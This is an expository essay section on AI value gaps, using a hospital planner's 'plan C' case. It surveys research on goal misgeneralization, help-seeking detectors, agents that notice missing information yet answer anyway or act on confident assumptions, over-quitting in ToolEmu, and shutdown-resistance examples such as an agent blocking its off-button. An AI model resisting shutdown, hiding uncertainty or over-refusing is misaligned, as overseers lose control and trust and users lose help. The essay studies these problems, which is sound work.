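The hospital could look for a verdict about plan C by testing whether the description planners hear first still affects their scores after reflection. Suppose it randomly assigns a hundred planners to hear about twenty people or about one patient with backups. It then gives everyone both descriptions and a month to read and argue, and asks for their scores again. Planners may still disagree because their values can differ, so the hospital would compare the two groups' scores rather than look for agreement. If both groups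 give the same mix of scores, the first description had no lasting effect, which favours the view that the wording was obscuring real verdicts. If those who first heard about "people" still give higher scores, some planners' final verdicts depend on the wording they heard first, which favours the view that they had no verdict before.

Neither result would be conclusive. Planners might agree at the end only because they all heard the same eloquent speaker in the last week. If they don't converge in a month, they might in a year. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 15-second delay shows that brief reflection isn't enough to remove these effects, but it is weak evidence about what much longer reflection would do.

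With a model, the hospital can repeat a question thousands of times, but the average of independent scores between 10 and 200 will always settle on some number, whether or not the model has a verdict. The distribution of the scores is more informative than their average. If they cluster around 100, a natural explanation is that there is a single verdict and the scores vary around it, as a scale's readings vary around a true weight. If half are 10 and half are 200, the average is 105, a score the model never gives.

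Averaging also doesn't remove any effect of the wording. The hospital could average over descriptions as well, but someone would have to choose them. If nine questions out of ten use the word "people", the average is 181, and if nine out of ten use "backups", it is 29. A developer can remove the variation by making the model always give its most probable answer. A model with a 51% chance of answering 200 would then answer 200 every time, without having learned anything more about copies.

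Another test is to look at which comparisons are unstable. If the planner's answers vary because of noise, she should reverse herself mostly when two plans are close in value. She might sometimes rank plan B, at 40, above plan A, at 50. If they vary because she has no settled way to count copies, she could be reliable about plans A and B and still reverse herself whenever a plan involves copies. The improvement test used earlier can help separate the two explanations, since raising plan A to 80 should end the reversals if she values plan C at 50, give or take 10.

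## Whether missing verdicts are easier to detect than wrong ones

The hospital can test for instability without knowing the right score for plan C. It can compare the model's scores with each other to see whether they change from run to run, or from one description to another. If the model returned 200 every time, these tests would find nothing, and only someone who knew that the right score was 10 could detect the error. This suggests that crashes are easier to detect than wrong verdicts, because the model's own scores are enough to reveal a crash.

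### What a program can check by itself

Suppose the hospital's program is run on 1,000 plans, leaves 10 scores blank and gets another 10 wrong. A computer can list the blanks immediately. It can also find contradictions by applying each clause of the policy separately and comparing the results. But the planner has to score some plans herself to find the wrong scores. If she checks 100 plans at random, she has about a one-in-three chance of missing all 10 errors.

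This advantage is smaller before a difficult case arises. The policy's two clauses about minds and continuing patients conflict only when a plan involves copies, so the program could score ordinary plans for twenty years without any sign of trouble. To find the conflict earlier, someone would have to think to test the policy on a case like plan C, and anyone who did could also have asked the planner for her own score.

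Engineers who study dependable computing call a failure signalled if something in the system detects it and warns the user, and unsignalled otherwise. They classify this separately from what went wrong, such as whether the system gave a wrong output or stopped. Crashes and wrong verdicts can therefore each be signalled or unsignalled.

| | Signalled | Unsignalled |
|---|---|---|
| No verdict | The program reports that the register has no rule for copies | The program enters 0 for plan C and ranks it last |
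| Wrong verdict | The program prints 200 and warns that the plan has more patients than the ward has beds | The program prints 200 |

The warning about beds works without the right score, but the programmer had to guess in advance what a wrong score would look like. Warnings can also miss a real failure or raise a false alarm. The bed warning would be a false alarm if the planner counts every digital copy as a patient, because copies don't need beds.

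Engineers also call a failure consistent if all users get the same incorrect result, and inconsistent if some get a different one. If one doctor reads 200 for plan C and another reads 10, they know something is wrong as soon as they compare results. People often discover unstable and framing-sensitive verdicts this way. Comparing results won't help if both doctors read 200 because the formula is wrong, or if both read a default of 0 because the program has no verdict.

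The hardest faults to detect are in the specification. A program may do exactly what its specification requires and still produce a result that its users find unacceptable. People may recognise such a failure only afterwards, from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it was a failure. The best reason to think that wrong verdicts are harder to detect than missing ones is that no check against the specification can find this kind of failure.

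### A small error with no symptoms

A small error of this kind can do a lot of harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) studies reward functions that confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. In its example, Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health, but an assistant that learns from her choices could conclude that she enjoys them.

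Even slight confusion can provably lead to the worst possible result. The proof uses an environment with three states: a common state worth 0, an intermediate state worth −1, and a goal state worth a large reward. The agent can reach the goal only through the intermediate state, and after reaching the goal it returns to the common state for a long time.

In a medical version, suppose a treatment takes one day and lowers the patient's welfare by 1 unit, the cure on the next day adds 101, and on average 98 days pass before anyone needs treatment again. The program scores everything correctly except a day of treatment, which it scores at +5 instead of −1 because it learned from people who chose treatment to get the cure.

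| Policy | Average per day by the program's scores | True average per day |
|---|---|---|
| Treat the patient, then let the cure follow | (5 + 101)/100 = 1.06 | (−1 + 101)/100 = 1 |
| Continue the treatment forever | 5 | −1 |

The program continues the treatment forever, which gives the lowest average that any policy can have. Marklund and colleagues describe the distortion in general, apart from changes of scale, as

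distorted reward = (1 − *β*) × true reward + *β* × value,

where a state's value is the future reward it leads to, and *β* is the degree of confusion. For any fixed *β* above 0, they prove that maximising the distorted reward gives the worst average in their example, provided that the goal is valuable enough and hard enough to reach again.

The theorem covers only this example. Marklund and colleagues expect similar results in more complicated environments where the best states are hard to revisit and the agent can remain in a bad but promising one. They leave a general proof to later work. They also show how a standard method of learning from choices could cause the distortion. If people choose between next steps based on what they expect to follow, but the method assumes they care only about the immediate reward, the method will learn each state's value instead of its reward, even with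 unlimited data.

A reward function like this gives every state a definite score, gives the same score each time, and never ranks states in a circle, so it would pass every check for a crash. A doctor who saw the treatment continue for a month would object, but only because she knows what the treatment is for.

### Crashes that look like answers

The argument so far assumes that a specification produces an error or a blank when it has no basis for a score. Written rules often do this. But a neural network returns a number even when it has no basis for one, so a gap in what it has learned is likely to cause a failure with no warning.

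Such a gap may be harder to find than an ordinary error. If the network scores plan B at 60, the planner can find the mistake by working out that plan B is worth 40. If it scores plan C at 200 and she has no figure for plan C, she has nothing to compare the 200 with. She would have to realise that she has no verdict of her own, and seeing a definite score on the screen might make that less likely.

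One could argue that crashes are easy to detect because the network should show signs of uncertainty when it goes beyond its training. Researchers have tested this in CoinRun, a video game in which an agent starts at the left of each level and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin to a random place, the agents still avoided obstacles and enemies competently, but they could miss the coin and run to the end of the level. This happened less often when the coin's position had varied more during training.

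On the original training levels, going to the coin and going to the right-hand wall earn the same reward, so training doesn't determine which one is the goal. The designer's standard does determine it, because she wants the agent to get the coin. The moved coin is therefore an omission as defined earlier, and a good detector would flag it before the agent ran past it.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) let such an agent ask for help. The mentor was a second agent, which they had trained on levels with moved coins. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose the first agent's next action.

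Trinh and colleagues first tried five triggers based on the agent's uncertainty about what to do. At each step, the agent gives every action a probability. With one trigger, the agent asked for help when the highest probability was low. With another, it asked when the probabilities were spread widely, and the rest used similar measures. They set the thresholds using the training levels. For example, the agent might ask whenever its highest probability was lower than in 80% of its training steps.

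All five triggers helped about equally. But the agent usually asked for help at the right-hand wall, and rarely when it met the coin in the middle of the level. It may have become uncertain only when the level didn't end as usual, and by then it had already made its mistake.

Trinh and colleagues then tried Deep-SVDD, a method that learns what normal inputs look like and measures how far a new one departs from them. It did barely better than the five triggers when applied to the image on the screen, but clearly better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the image. However, an agent that asked at random, with a fixed probability at each step, did about as well as Deep-SVDD and significantly better than the five triggers. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random requests helped because more of them came early in the level.

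To see how good a detector could be, the researchers trained two more on the test levels, which a developer normally couldn't do. Both did far better than every other method. The one that took the screen as input asked for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other, which took only the agent's internal representation as input, asked 6.1% of the time when the coin was present and 13.4% when it was absent. It tended to ask near ledges, where many of the coins were.

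This suggests that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. During training, running to the right always led to the coin, so the agent didn't need to represent it separately. If the representation does leave out the coin, the claim that crashes are visible from inside the system fails here, because a detector that reads only the agent's internal state can't find a change that doesn't affect that state.

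Plaut reports a later version of the experiment by Czempin and colleagues (2026), in which the mentor takes over for the rest of the level once the agent asks. Their baseline agent decided at random, at the start of each level, whether to ask.

| Method | When the agent asks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MaxProb | Its most likely action has a low probability | One of the two best methods |
| Heuristic | At random, with the same probability at every step | One of the two best methods |
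| Ensemble and SVDD | The detector rates the situation as unfamiliar | No better than the baseline |

Average returns ranged from roughly 8.2 to 9.6 out of 10, so even an agent that never asked for help must have collected most of the coins, presumably because many were on its way to the wall. MaxProb did relatively better than the similar trigger in the 2024 experiment, perhaps because a late request matters less if the mentor then finishes the level.

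The success of random asking is not very reassuring. The longer the agent spends in a level, the more likely it is to have asked, so the method roughly amounts to asking for help when a task takes too long. Plaut points out that this works only because going to the wall is harmless in CoinRun. If the wall killed the agent, asking after reaching it would be useless.

Plaut and his colleagues suspect that the standard detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than the ones researchers usually test them on. The detectors may do better with more obvious changes. However, *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh et al., 2025) compared 23 methods of deciding when to hand over control in 19 simulated environments and found that none was consistently the best. All of them fell far short of the best possible policies, and Danesh and his colleagues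 attribute this gap to the simple kind of policy that the methods use.

A developer also has to choose a detector before the unfamiliar cases arrive. Danesh and colleagues did this by training a weaker agent on only a few tasks, having the fully trained agent act as its expert, and keeping the policy for requesting help that worked best for the pair. The method requires an estimate of how well the full agent will do in the new environment. It also requires an expert who can do the task, and for plan C there may be no such expert.

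### Disagreement between models

Another way to look for gaps is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, on the same examples from different random starting settings and compare their scores. The models should mostly agree where the examples determine an answer. Elsewhere, the scores depend on each model's starting point and may be far apart.

Suppose the hospital trains five models on its records, and those records undervalue patients who miss appointments.

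| Plan | Scores from the five models | The planner's score |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 49, 50, 50, 50, 51 | 50 |
| Treat eight patients who often miss appointments | 19, 20, 20, 20, 21 | 40 |
| Plan C | 10, 60, 100, 150, 200 | None |

The planner can see that the models disagree about plan C without having a score of her own, so the disagreement is a useful warning. She gets no such warning about the eight patients, because all five models learned the same error from the same records. Adding more models wouldn't help. In Marklund's example, too, every model that learned from the same choices would confuse the same means with the same ends.

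This seems to support the view that missing verdicts are easier to detect, but models can also fill a gap the same way as each other. If all five take the number of patient files as an input, they may all score plan C at about 200, a figure with no basis in the planner's values. Comparing their scores would then not reveal the gap, just as it did not reveal the shared error.

Disagreement among the models also doesn't show whether data or a verdict is missing. The five models may disagree about a rare disease because the records contain only three cases of it, even though the planner knows exactly how much treatment is worth. Their scores could look just like the scores for plan C. The hospital can resolve the disagreement about the disease by asking the planner, but asking her about plan C may only show that she doesn't know.

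### Noticing a gap and answering anyway

Language models provide some better evidence that a system can contain signs of its own failures. Plaut and his colleagues gave 15 models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and recorded the probability that each model gave to its chosen answer. In models trained for chat, these probabilities were poorly calibrated, so answers with a probability of 90% were not right 90% of the time. But correct answers still tended to have higher probabilities than wrong ones, and this tendency was stronger in more capable models.

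A probability can be useful in this way even if its size is misleading. A model that gives 90% to every right answer and 80% to every wrong one is badly calibrated, but anyone who knows this can separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. So a wrong verdict can sometimes leave traces inside the system too, but finding a cutoff between 80% and 90% requires questions with known answers.

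Even when a system detects a gap, it may not tell its user. In *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models that write out their reasoning before answering, using questions that lacked a fact needed to answer them. Another language model judged whether each model recognised in its reasoning that something was missing, and the researchers then checked whether it abstained in its final answer.

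| Model | Recognised the gap | Abstained |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 18.6% |
| The same model, told to check for missing information first | 56.5% | 52.7% |
| The same model, after special training | 88.7% | 88.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 21.1% |
| The same model, told to check for missing information first | 72.8% | 65.8% |
| The same model, after special training | 72.9% | 72.4% |

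Without instructions or training, both models answered about 60% of the questions they had recognised as missing information. They mentioned the missing fact in their reasoning, but a user who read only the answer saw an ordinary verdict, with no sign that it was unsupported. A program that enters 0 for a blank field similarly hides the fact that a value is missing.

The special training made each model label a question as answerable or unanswerable before trying to solve it, and stop if it was unanswerable. This almost closed the gap between recognising that a question was unanswerable and abstaining. It also lowered the share of correct answers on answerable questions, from 91.8% to 86.8% for the DeepSeek model and from 97.5% to 93.4% for Qwen3. The trained Qwen3 model still failed to recognise missing information in more than a quarter of the incomplete questions, and did no better at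 this than the untrained model with the right instructions.

Gu and colleagues tested gaps in questions, which differ from gaps in values. If the planner forgets to enter how long each copy will run, a model could detect that it can't calculate patient-years. Once she enters ten years, the description of plan C is complete, and a check for missing information would find nothing wrong, even though she might still not know how many patients to count.

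The problem also affects more practical work. In *HiL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) tested the leading coding agents of the time on tasks with obstacles that only a person could clear up. The agents succeeded on 75–89% of the tasks when they had full information, but on 4–24% when they had to detect for themselves that something was unclear. Elfeki and colleagues report that the agents filled the gaps with confident assumptions and carried on, without stopping with an error or mentioning any uncertainty.

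The obstacles included missing information, ambiguous requests and contradictory information, and the agents could discover them only as the work progressed. The benchmark's paper, *HiL Bench*, describes three patterns in the failures. Some agents confidently held a false belief and detected no gap. Others detected a lot of uncertainty and still made errors. A third group asked for help, but their questions were broad and imprecise. The benchmark scores both how many obstacles an agent's questions uncover and how many of the questions are relevant, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything.

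A simple program that compared every clause with every other would have stopped at a contradiction in the instructions. The coding agents are far more capable, but their flexibility makes it easy for them to continue past one. Access to a person doesn't solve this by itself. A follow-up paper, *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026), reports that agents with a tool for asking a human solved at most about 30% of incompletely specified tasks within three attempts, compared with 80–90% with full information. Elfeki and colleagues found that training can improve agents' judgement about when to ask, so this weakness may not last.

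### Confusion as a warning sign

Feeling confused can warn people that something is wrong. In the 2018 discussion about human value functions, a commenter used this to argue that people are less like machine-learning systems than Dai had suggested. The commenter argued that people should be able to detect an input that misleads their intuition, because they can reason explicitly and have some knowledge of what they know.

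Dai accepted that intuition and explicit reasoning can check each other, and that people feel confused when the two disagree. This could happen to the hospital planner. When she visits the ward, she feels that she is meeting twenty people, but the argument that memories make a person who they are implies that there is only one. Her confusion is good evidence that she doesn't yet have a verdict on plan C.

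The check has the same weakness as an ensemble. Dai pointed out that intuition and reasoning can both be wrong in the same direction, often when people want a particular conclusion. If the planner wants her hospital to be famous for its copies, she may feel that there are twenty patients and also find an argument for it. Dai added that a person can be so confident in one of the two that it overrides the other. In either case she won't feel confused, and she may have no more basis for her answer than before. The philosophers' ratings of the boxcar cases also suggest that feeling sure is a poor guide to having a settled verdict.

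Dai thought the check might often be good enough to protect people from being misled by others, although Nazism, conspiracy theories and cults could be cases where it failed. Dai doubted it would withstand much stronger optimisation, such as that of a system that could search a vast number of arguments for one that satisfied both a person's intuition and her reasoning.

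## Whether a system that gives no verdict is safer and easier to correct

Suppose the hospital's program does detect that it has no basis for scoring plan C, and stops instead of printing 200. This seems safer in one respect, because nobody can act on a score that was never printed. But the patient in plan C is dying, and if nobody decides in time, he gets no copies.

### When stopping is safe

*Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts when it fails, before any other part of the system can see the effects of the failure. The other processors can detect that it has halted and read what it saved in a protected store that survives the failure, so one of them can take over its work. If the processor had kept running and sent out wrong numbers, the others would first have had to work out which numbers to trust. No real machine always halts this way,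 so Schlichting and Schneider aimed for processors that do so with high probability.

Halting is useful in this design because the engineers have prepared the rest of the system for it. Similarly, for stopping to be safe outside a computer, a system needs a state it can stay in without doing harm, someone who can take over, and enough time for that person to act.

A parked driverless car usually meets these conditions. If it can't identify an object behind it, it can stay where it is until a technician arrives, and the passenger is merely late. An aircraft in flight has no harmless resting state, because it keeps moving when its computers stop giving commands. Its designers rely on backup computers and on pilots who can take over quickly. A driverless car on a motorway has to reach the hard shoulder before it can stop safely, so it needs a reliable way to get there even when it can't identify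 what is ahead.

The hospital's blank field is harmless for some plans and dangerous for others. If the program stops over two paintings for the lobby, the walls stay bare for another month, but a delay over plan C causes harm that nobody can undo. The planner can make the decision herself, but this helps the patient only if she makes it while he is still alive.

### Waiting until wishes agree

In some designs for very powerful AI systems, giving no verdict is a safeguard. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that such a system should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. He allowed for cases without a clear answer, using "spread" when a person's extrapolated wishes are unpredictable and "muddle" when they contradict themselves. For example, someone is muddled about a banana if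 he wouldn't want it once he had it, but would complain if he didn't get it.

Spread and muddle both count against acting. The system should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and stopping it should take less agreement than starting it. If the planner's three ideal selves were the only people concerned, the system could fund plan A over plan B, because all three rank A higher. It would not choose between plans A and C, because the three selves rank them differently.

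Critics of the proposal doubt that people would agree enough for the system to do much. If Carlsmith is right that one person's reflection could lead to several different conclusions, billions of people are even less likely to reach the same one. A system that waits for agreement might never act, and it would not prevent harm from less scrupulous systems in the meantime.

How often the system gives no verdict also depends on which question someone puts to it. Suppose everybody wants to stop an epidemic, but half want to vaccinate the old first and half the young. If the question is which programme to run, people disagree, so the system gives no verdict and people die whom both groups wanted to save. Everyone would agree, however, if the question were whether to run one of the programmes or neither. The system could then pick one by lot, but only if people also agreed to that procedure.

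### Telling language models that they may quit

AI agents that use software tools often receive vague requests and have to either guess the meaning or stop. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested whether telling such agents that they may quit makes them safer. They gave 12 language models 144 tasks in ToolEmu, a test in which another language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and patient records. Each request was innocent but left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to send all their Bitcoin to the address in a saved note, but the note contains two addresses.

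Each model attempted the tasks under three sets of instructions. One didn't mention quitting, another allowed the agent to quit at any time, and the most detailed required it to quit if none of its possible actions was clearly safe or if it needed more information to act carefully. A language model then scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

Permission to quit raised the average safety score by 0.17. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered average helpfulness by only 0.03. The table covers five of the models, all of which now have successors, and compares both approaches with a baseline that doesn't mention quitting.

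| Model | Share of tasks quit | Safety score | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19% | 0.85 → 1.14 | 1.06 → 1.12 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The average loss of helpfulness is small partly because some models hardly ever quit. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its score. Claude 4 Sonnet abandoned nearly three-quarters of its tasks but was about as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues infer that agents mostly quit tasks they would have got wrong anyway. That is plausible for this test, whose designers chose tasks with hidden risks. In ordinary work, where more of the vague requests are harmless, the same caution would probably reduce helpfulness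 more.

The safety score also favours quitting, because it rates the risks of the actions an agent takes, and an agent that does nothing gets full marks. The score in effect counts doing nothing as harmless, though ToolEmu includes an emergency dispatch system, where doing nothing could be the most dangerous choice.

Plaut, who supervised the study, also points out that it did not test instructions that stressed safety without offering the option to quit. The detailed instructions told agents to be careful as well as when to quit, so the warning alone might account for some of the improvement. Permission to quit was not enough for some agents. In the Bitcoin task, an agent that was told only that it could quit noticed that there were two addresses, reasoned that it had to finish the task to be helpful, and sent the money to the first one.

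### Guarantees for an agent that can ask

An agent that asks for help can do better than one that only stops, provided it asks before doing something irreversible. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, such an agent can do almost as well as the mentor it asks, while needing the mentor less and less.

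They start with a case where an agent can't safely learn by trial. It has two actions, one leading to a high reward forever and the other to a low one, and nothing distinguishes them in advance. No method can guarantee a good result, because the agent finds out which action is bad only after its choice has become permanent. A mentor who knows which action is good removes the problem.

The agent in the proof mostly follows an ordinary learning algorithm. Before it takes an action the algorithm suggests, it looks for a sufficiently similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that action. If it finds one, it goes ahead. If not, it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do. As the run gets longer, the agent's average shortfall from the mentor's results and the share of steps on which it asks for help both fall towards zero.

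The proof needs advice to carry over between similar situations. Let *m*(*s*) be the mentor's choice in situation *s*, and let *μ*(*s*, *a*) be the chance of avoiding catastrophe by taking action *a* there. The assumption is that for any two situations *s* and *s*′,

|*μ*(*s*, *m*(*s*)) − *μ*(*s*, *m*(*s*′))| ≤ *L* × distance(*s*, *s*′),

where *L* is a constant. A doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should be almost as good for a 3.1 mm spot. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), a companion paper, shows that catastrophe is unavoidable in some environments without an assumption of this kind. The agent must also measure the distances perfectly, which Plaut calls unrealistic.

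The agent can take a very long time to become self-sufficient. If describing a situation takes *n* numbers, the bound on the agent's questions over *T* steps grows like *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2). Ignoring constants, the bound for a million steps is about 32,000 questions when *n* is 1 and about 530,000 when *n* is 10. An agent that asked 530,000 questions would be asking on more than half of its steps, although that share would keep falling over a longer run.

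The hospital could have trouble with both the distance measure and the mentor. If its program describes a plan by the number of patient files and the years each one gains, plan C has the same description as a plan that gives twenty ordinary patients ten years each. The program would find a close match and not consult the planner. With a better distance measure it would consult her, and she would have to act by Friday. The theorem would then guarantee that the program does about as well as she does, which is of little use if she is guessing. The theorem also doesn't establish whether plan C should count as twenty patients.

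### Caution with nobody to ask

Plaut expects commercial pressure to lead to more agents than people can supervise, and even a willing supervisor may take too long to answer. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) therefore studies an agent with no mentor. In each round, the agent sees a new situation and either acts or abstains. If it abstains, its reward is always 0 and it learns nothing. If it acts, its reward is at most 1 but has no lower limit. The agent knows that acting has a positive reward in one familiar situation, and that the reward can't change faster than a fixed rate as situations become less similar to that one.

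They proved that such an agent needs caution, because one that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss if very unfamiliar situations are common enough. They also proved that caution can't always prevent large losses. Suppose there are 1,000 rounds, and every situation is 1,000 units away from the familiar one. Acting might earn 1 each time, or it might lose 999, and the agent can't tell which without trying. It could lose 999 at once by trying, or miss 1,000 rounds of earning 1 by never trying. Either way, it risks a loss about as large as the number of rounds, so no algorithm can guarantee that the average loss per round will shrink.

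Between these extremes, the algorithm defines a trusted region around the familiar situation and always abstains outside it. The region's radius is the natural logarithm of the number of rounds, about 7 for 1,000 rounds and 14 for a million. The agent divides the region into small cells and acts in each cell until it has enough evidence that acting there is harmful. If situations arrive independently from one fixed distribution, the average loss compared with the best possible choices falls towards zero as the number of rounds grows.

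All of this holds only if abstaining is always worth 0. That may be nearly true for a robot that can put down its tools and wait, but in plan C the patient is worse off for every week that the program abstains. Liaw and Plaut's results give the hospital a reason to be cautious about funding strange new treatments, but they don't justify thinking that declining to fund them is harmless.

### Controlling how often a model abstains

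A developer who wants a model to abstain sometimes, but not too often, might try to set the rate through training. In the schemes described earlier that assign a reward to abstaining, a model should answer when its chance of being right exceeds a threshold that depends on the rewards. With +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 raises this threshold from 0% to 5%. The model should therefore answer gradually less often as the reward for abstaining rises.

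In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that raising the reward for abstaining did not steadily make a model abstain more. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three sets of factual questions, using different rewards for abstaining. The model answered nearly every question when the reward was −1, but the share it answered dropped abruptly at −0.9. Raising the reward further had little effect, and sometimes the model answered slightly more. The table shows how often it answered at three of the higher rewards.

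| Reward for abstaining | Threshold by the formula | Natural Questions | PopQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 52% | 19% | 74% |
| 0 | 50% | 51% | 20% | 73% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 47% | 23% | 73% |

On PopQA, the model answered more questions when the reward for abstaining was higher, the opposite of what the developer would want. For this model and two others, the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points across these three rewards in eight of nine combinations of model and question set.

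The developer can get finer control by leaving the decision whether to answer outside the model. Zhang and colleagues trained models only to answer correctly, then used a separate estimate of confidence to withhold doubtful answers. Moving the confidence cutoff changes how often the system answers, without retraining. At the same share of questions answered, their best version gave wrong answers about 1.5 percentage points less often on average than the method that rewards abstaining, although it did better in only 17 of 27 comparisons.

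For the hospital, a separate cutoff would also make it clearer who decided how cautious the program should be. But someone has to calibrate the confidence estimate against known answers, and the planner has no known answers about copies. A cutoff that works well on ordinary plans might be far too low or too high for plan C.

### Repairing a score and making a decision

Once somebody notices the hospital's low score for the eight patients who often miss appointments, it is fairly simple to correct. The model returns 20 instead of 40 because of a false assumption about missed appointments, so an engineer removes the assumption and retrains the model. If the new model returns 40 for these patients and still returns 50 for plan A, she has good evidence that the repair worked. The repair takes skill, but she doesn't need anyone to approve a change in the hospital's priorities, because she is restoring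 the planner's priorities.

She has no known correct answer for plan C to test the program against. She could fill the blank field within a minute by making the program return 10 or 200, but the choice determines whether the hospital spends its money on copies. That decision belongs to someone who has to answer for it, such as the planner, the hospital's board or a legislature. Whoever makes it also has to consider how it affects decisions beyond plan C. If the board counts every copy as a patient, it can't later switch off twenty copies to save money without recording a loss of 200 patient-years, and it may have to ask each copy for consent to treatment.

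If an engineer mistakes a gap for an ordinary error, her guess can become hospital policy. She fills the blank field with a number, no test fails, and years later nobody remembers that there was a question. The opposite mistake is to treat the low score for the eight patients as an open moral question. The hospital will then convene a committee while they wait for treatment that the planner already knows is worth giving.

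A gap is easier to correct in some respects. The blank field shows where the decision is missing, whereas a wrong score may have influenced hundreds of decisions before anyone found it, and any model trained on those decisions has probably learned the same error. But the engineer may be able to fix a wrong score in an afternoon once she understands it, while the board could argue about copies for ten years before filling the gap.

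The board's decision may also need revising in a way that a repaired score doesn't. Suppose the board votes five to four to count each copy as half a patient, so plan C scores 100. If the program stores only the 100, later engineers can't tell it apart from scores that rest on settled views. It would be better to also store the vote and a date for reviewing it. The program could then flag other decisions that depend on the 100, and the board would know what to reconsider if it changed its mind.

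### Preference gaps that make an agent easier to shut down

So far the program has let people correct it, but a capable AI agent might not. If its goal is to process as many patient records as possible, it has a reason to prevent a shutdown, because it would process fewer records if it were shut down. Making it prefer shutdown would only give it a reason to get itself shut down instead of working. Making it exactly indifferent is fragile, because one extra record under either option would break the tie.

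Thornley, who defended incomplete preferences against the money-pump argument, proposes deliberately leaving a gap in an agent's preferences. The agent would have preferences between outcomes in which it runs for the same length of time, but no preference between running for a shorter and a longer time. As with the Fabergé egg and the wedding album, slightly improving one option doesn't create a preference.

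Suppose an agent at the hospital may run for one hour or four. Someone might press its shutdown button after the first hour, and the agent could spend a little time blocking the button.

| What the agent does | Records processed if it runs for one hour | Records processed if it runs for four hours | Chance of shutdown after one hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the button alone | 10 | 40 | 50% |
| Blocks the button | 9 | 39 | 5% |

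An agent that maximises the expected number of records blocks the button, because this raises the average from 25 to 37.5. Thornley's agent compares the two actions separately for each length of time it might run. Whether it runs for one hour or four, it ends up with one fewer record if it blocks the button. It also doesn't value the higher chance of running for longer, so it leaves the button alone.

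Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way of training such agents in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins, and could press a button to delay shutdown. Each agent made a series of attempts, and earned less reward for an attempt if it had already chosen the same run length in earlier ones. To earn the most, it had to vary the length and collect coins efficiently at each one. The agents learned to do both, choosing more or less at random between shorter and longer runs.

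These agents were very simple, so the experiment shows that the training method can work, but not that it would work on an advanced system. An agent that chooses randomly in training might also still give something up to avoid shutdown in a new situation. *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), by John Wentworth and David Lorell, argues that an agent with gaps in its preferences can have reason to commit in advance to a policy that fills them. An agent that did so might end up with a preference about shutdown. Thornley's reply to the money pump applies here too, since an agent that avoids losses by remembering what it turned down has less reason to fill its gaps.

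The table points to another weakness. Suppose the agent could move to a faster computer, where it would process 12 records in one hour or 45 in four, but where the shutdown button happened not to work. Moving is better at both lengths, so the agent would move. It wouldn't be trying to escape shutdown, but the person at the button still couldn't shut it down. The gap also does nothing to prevent harm while the agent is running.

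The designer wants the agent to stop when someone presses the shutdown button, so an agent with no preference about shutdown is missing part of her standard. She leaves the preference out because a slightly wrong one could make the agent resist her, and having no preference is less sensitive to small errors. If the proposal works, it is the clearest case in which giving no verdict is safer than trying to give the right one.

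### Paralysis and lost usefulness

Giving no verdict has drawbacks even when the system has a good reason to stop. Dai worried that an AI would face many choices it couldn't settle by itself, and wouldn't know how to ask about them without corrupting the values of the person it asked. If it were too careful, it might become too indecisive to act, or make a long series of poor choices that only seemed safe. If it weren't careful enough, it might change the person's values while trying to help.

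If the hospital's program asks the planner whether "these twenty people" should get ten more years, that single question may create the verdict the program was supposed to find. So an agent that asks for help does not always leave the decision to somebody else.

One person who replied to Dai thought that values should determine how long to wait, because most value systems treat doing nothing while others get ahead as bad. This works if more thought will eventually produce an answer. Suppose the planner expects that after more thought she will value plan C at either 10 or 200, with each equally likely. If she decides today by the average, she funds plan C, which scores 105 against plan A's 50. If she waits, she will fund plan A in the first case and plan C in the second, for an average of 125. Waiting therefore gains 20 patient-years, so if each month of delay loses 2, it is worthwhile to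 wait up to ten months. But if more thought would never settle the matter, each month loses 2 patient-years and gains nothing, and she may not be able to tell in advance which situation she is in.

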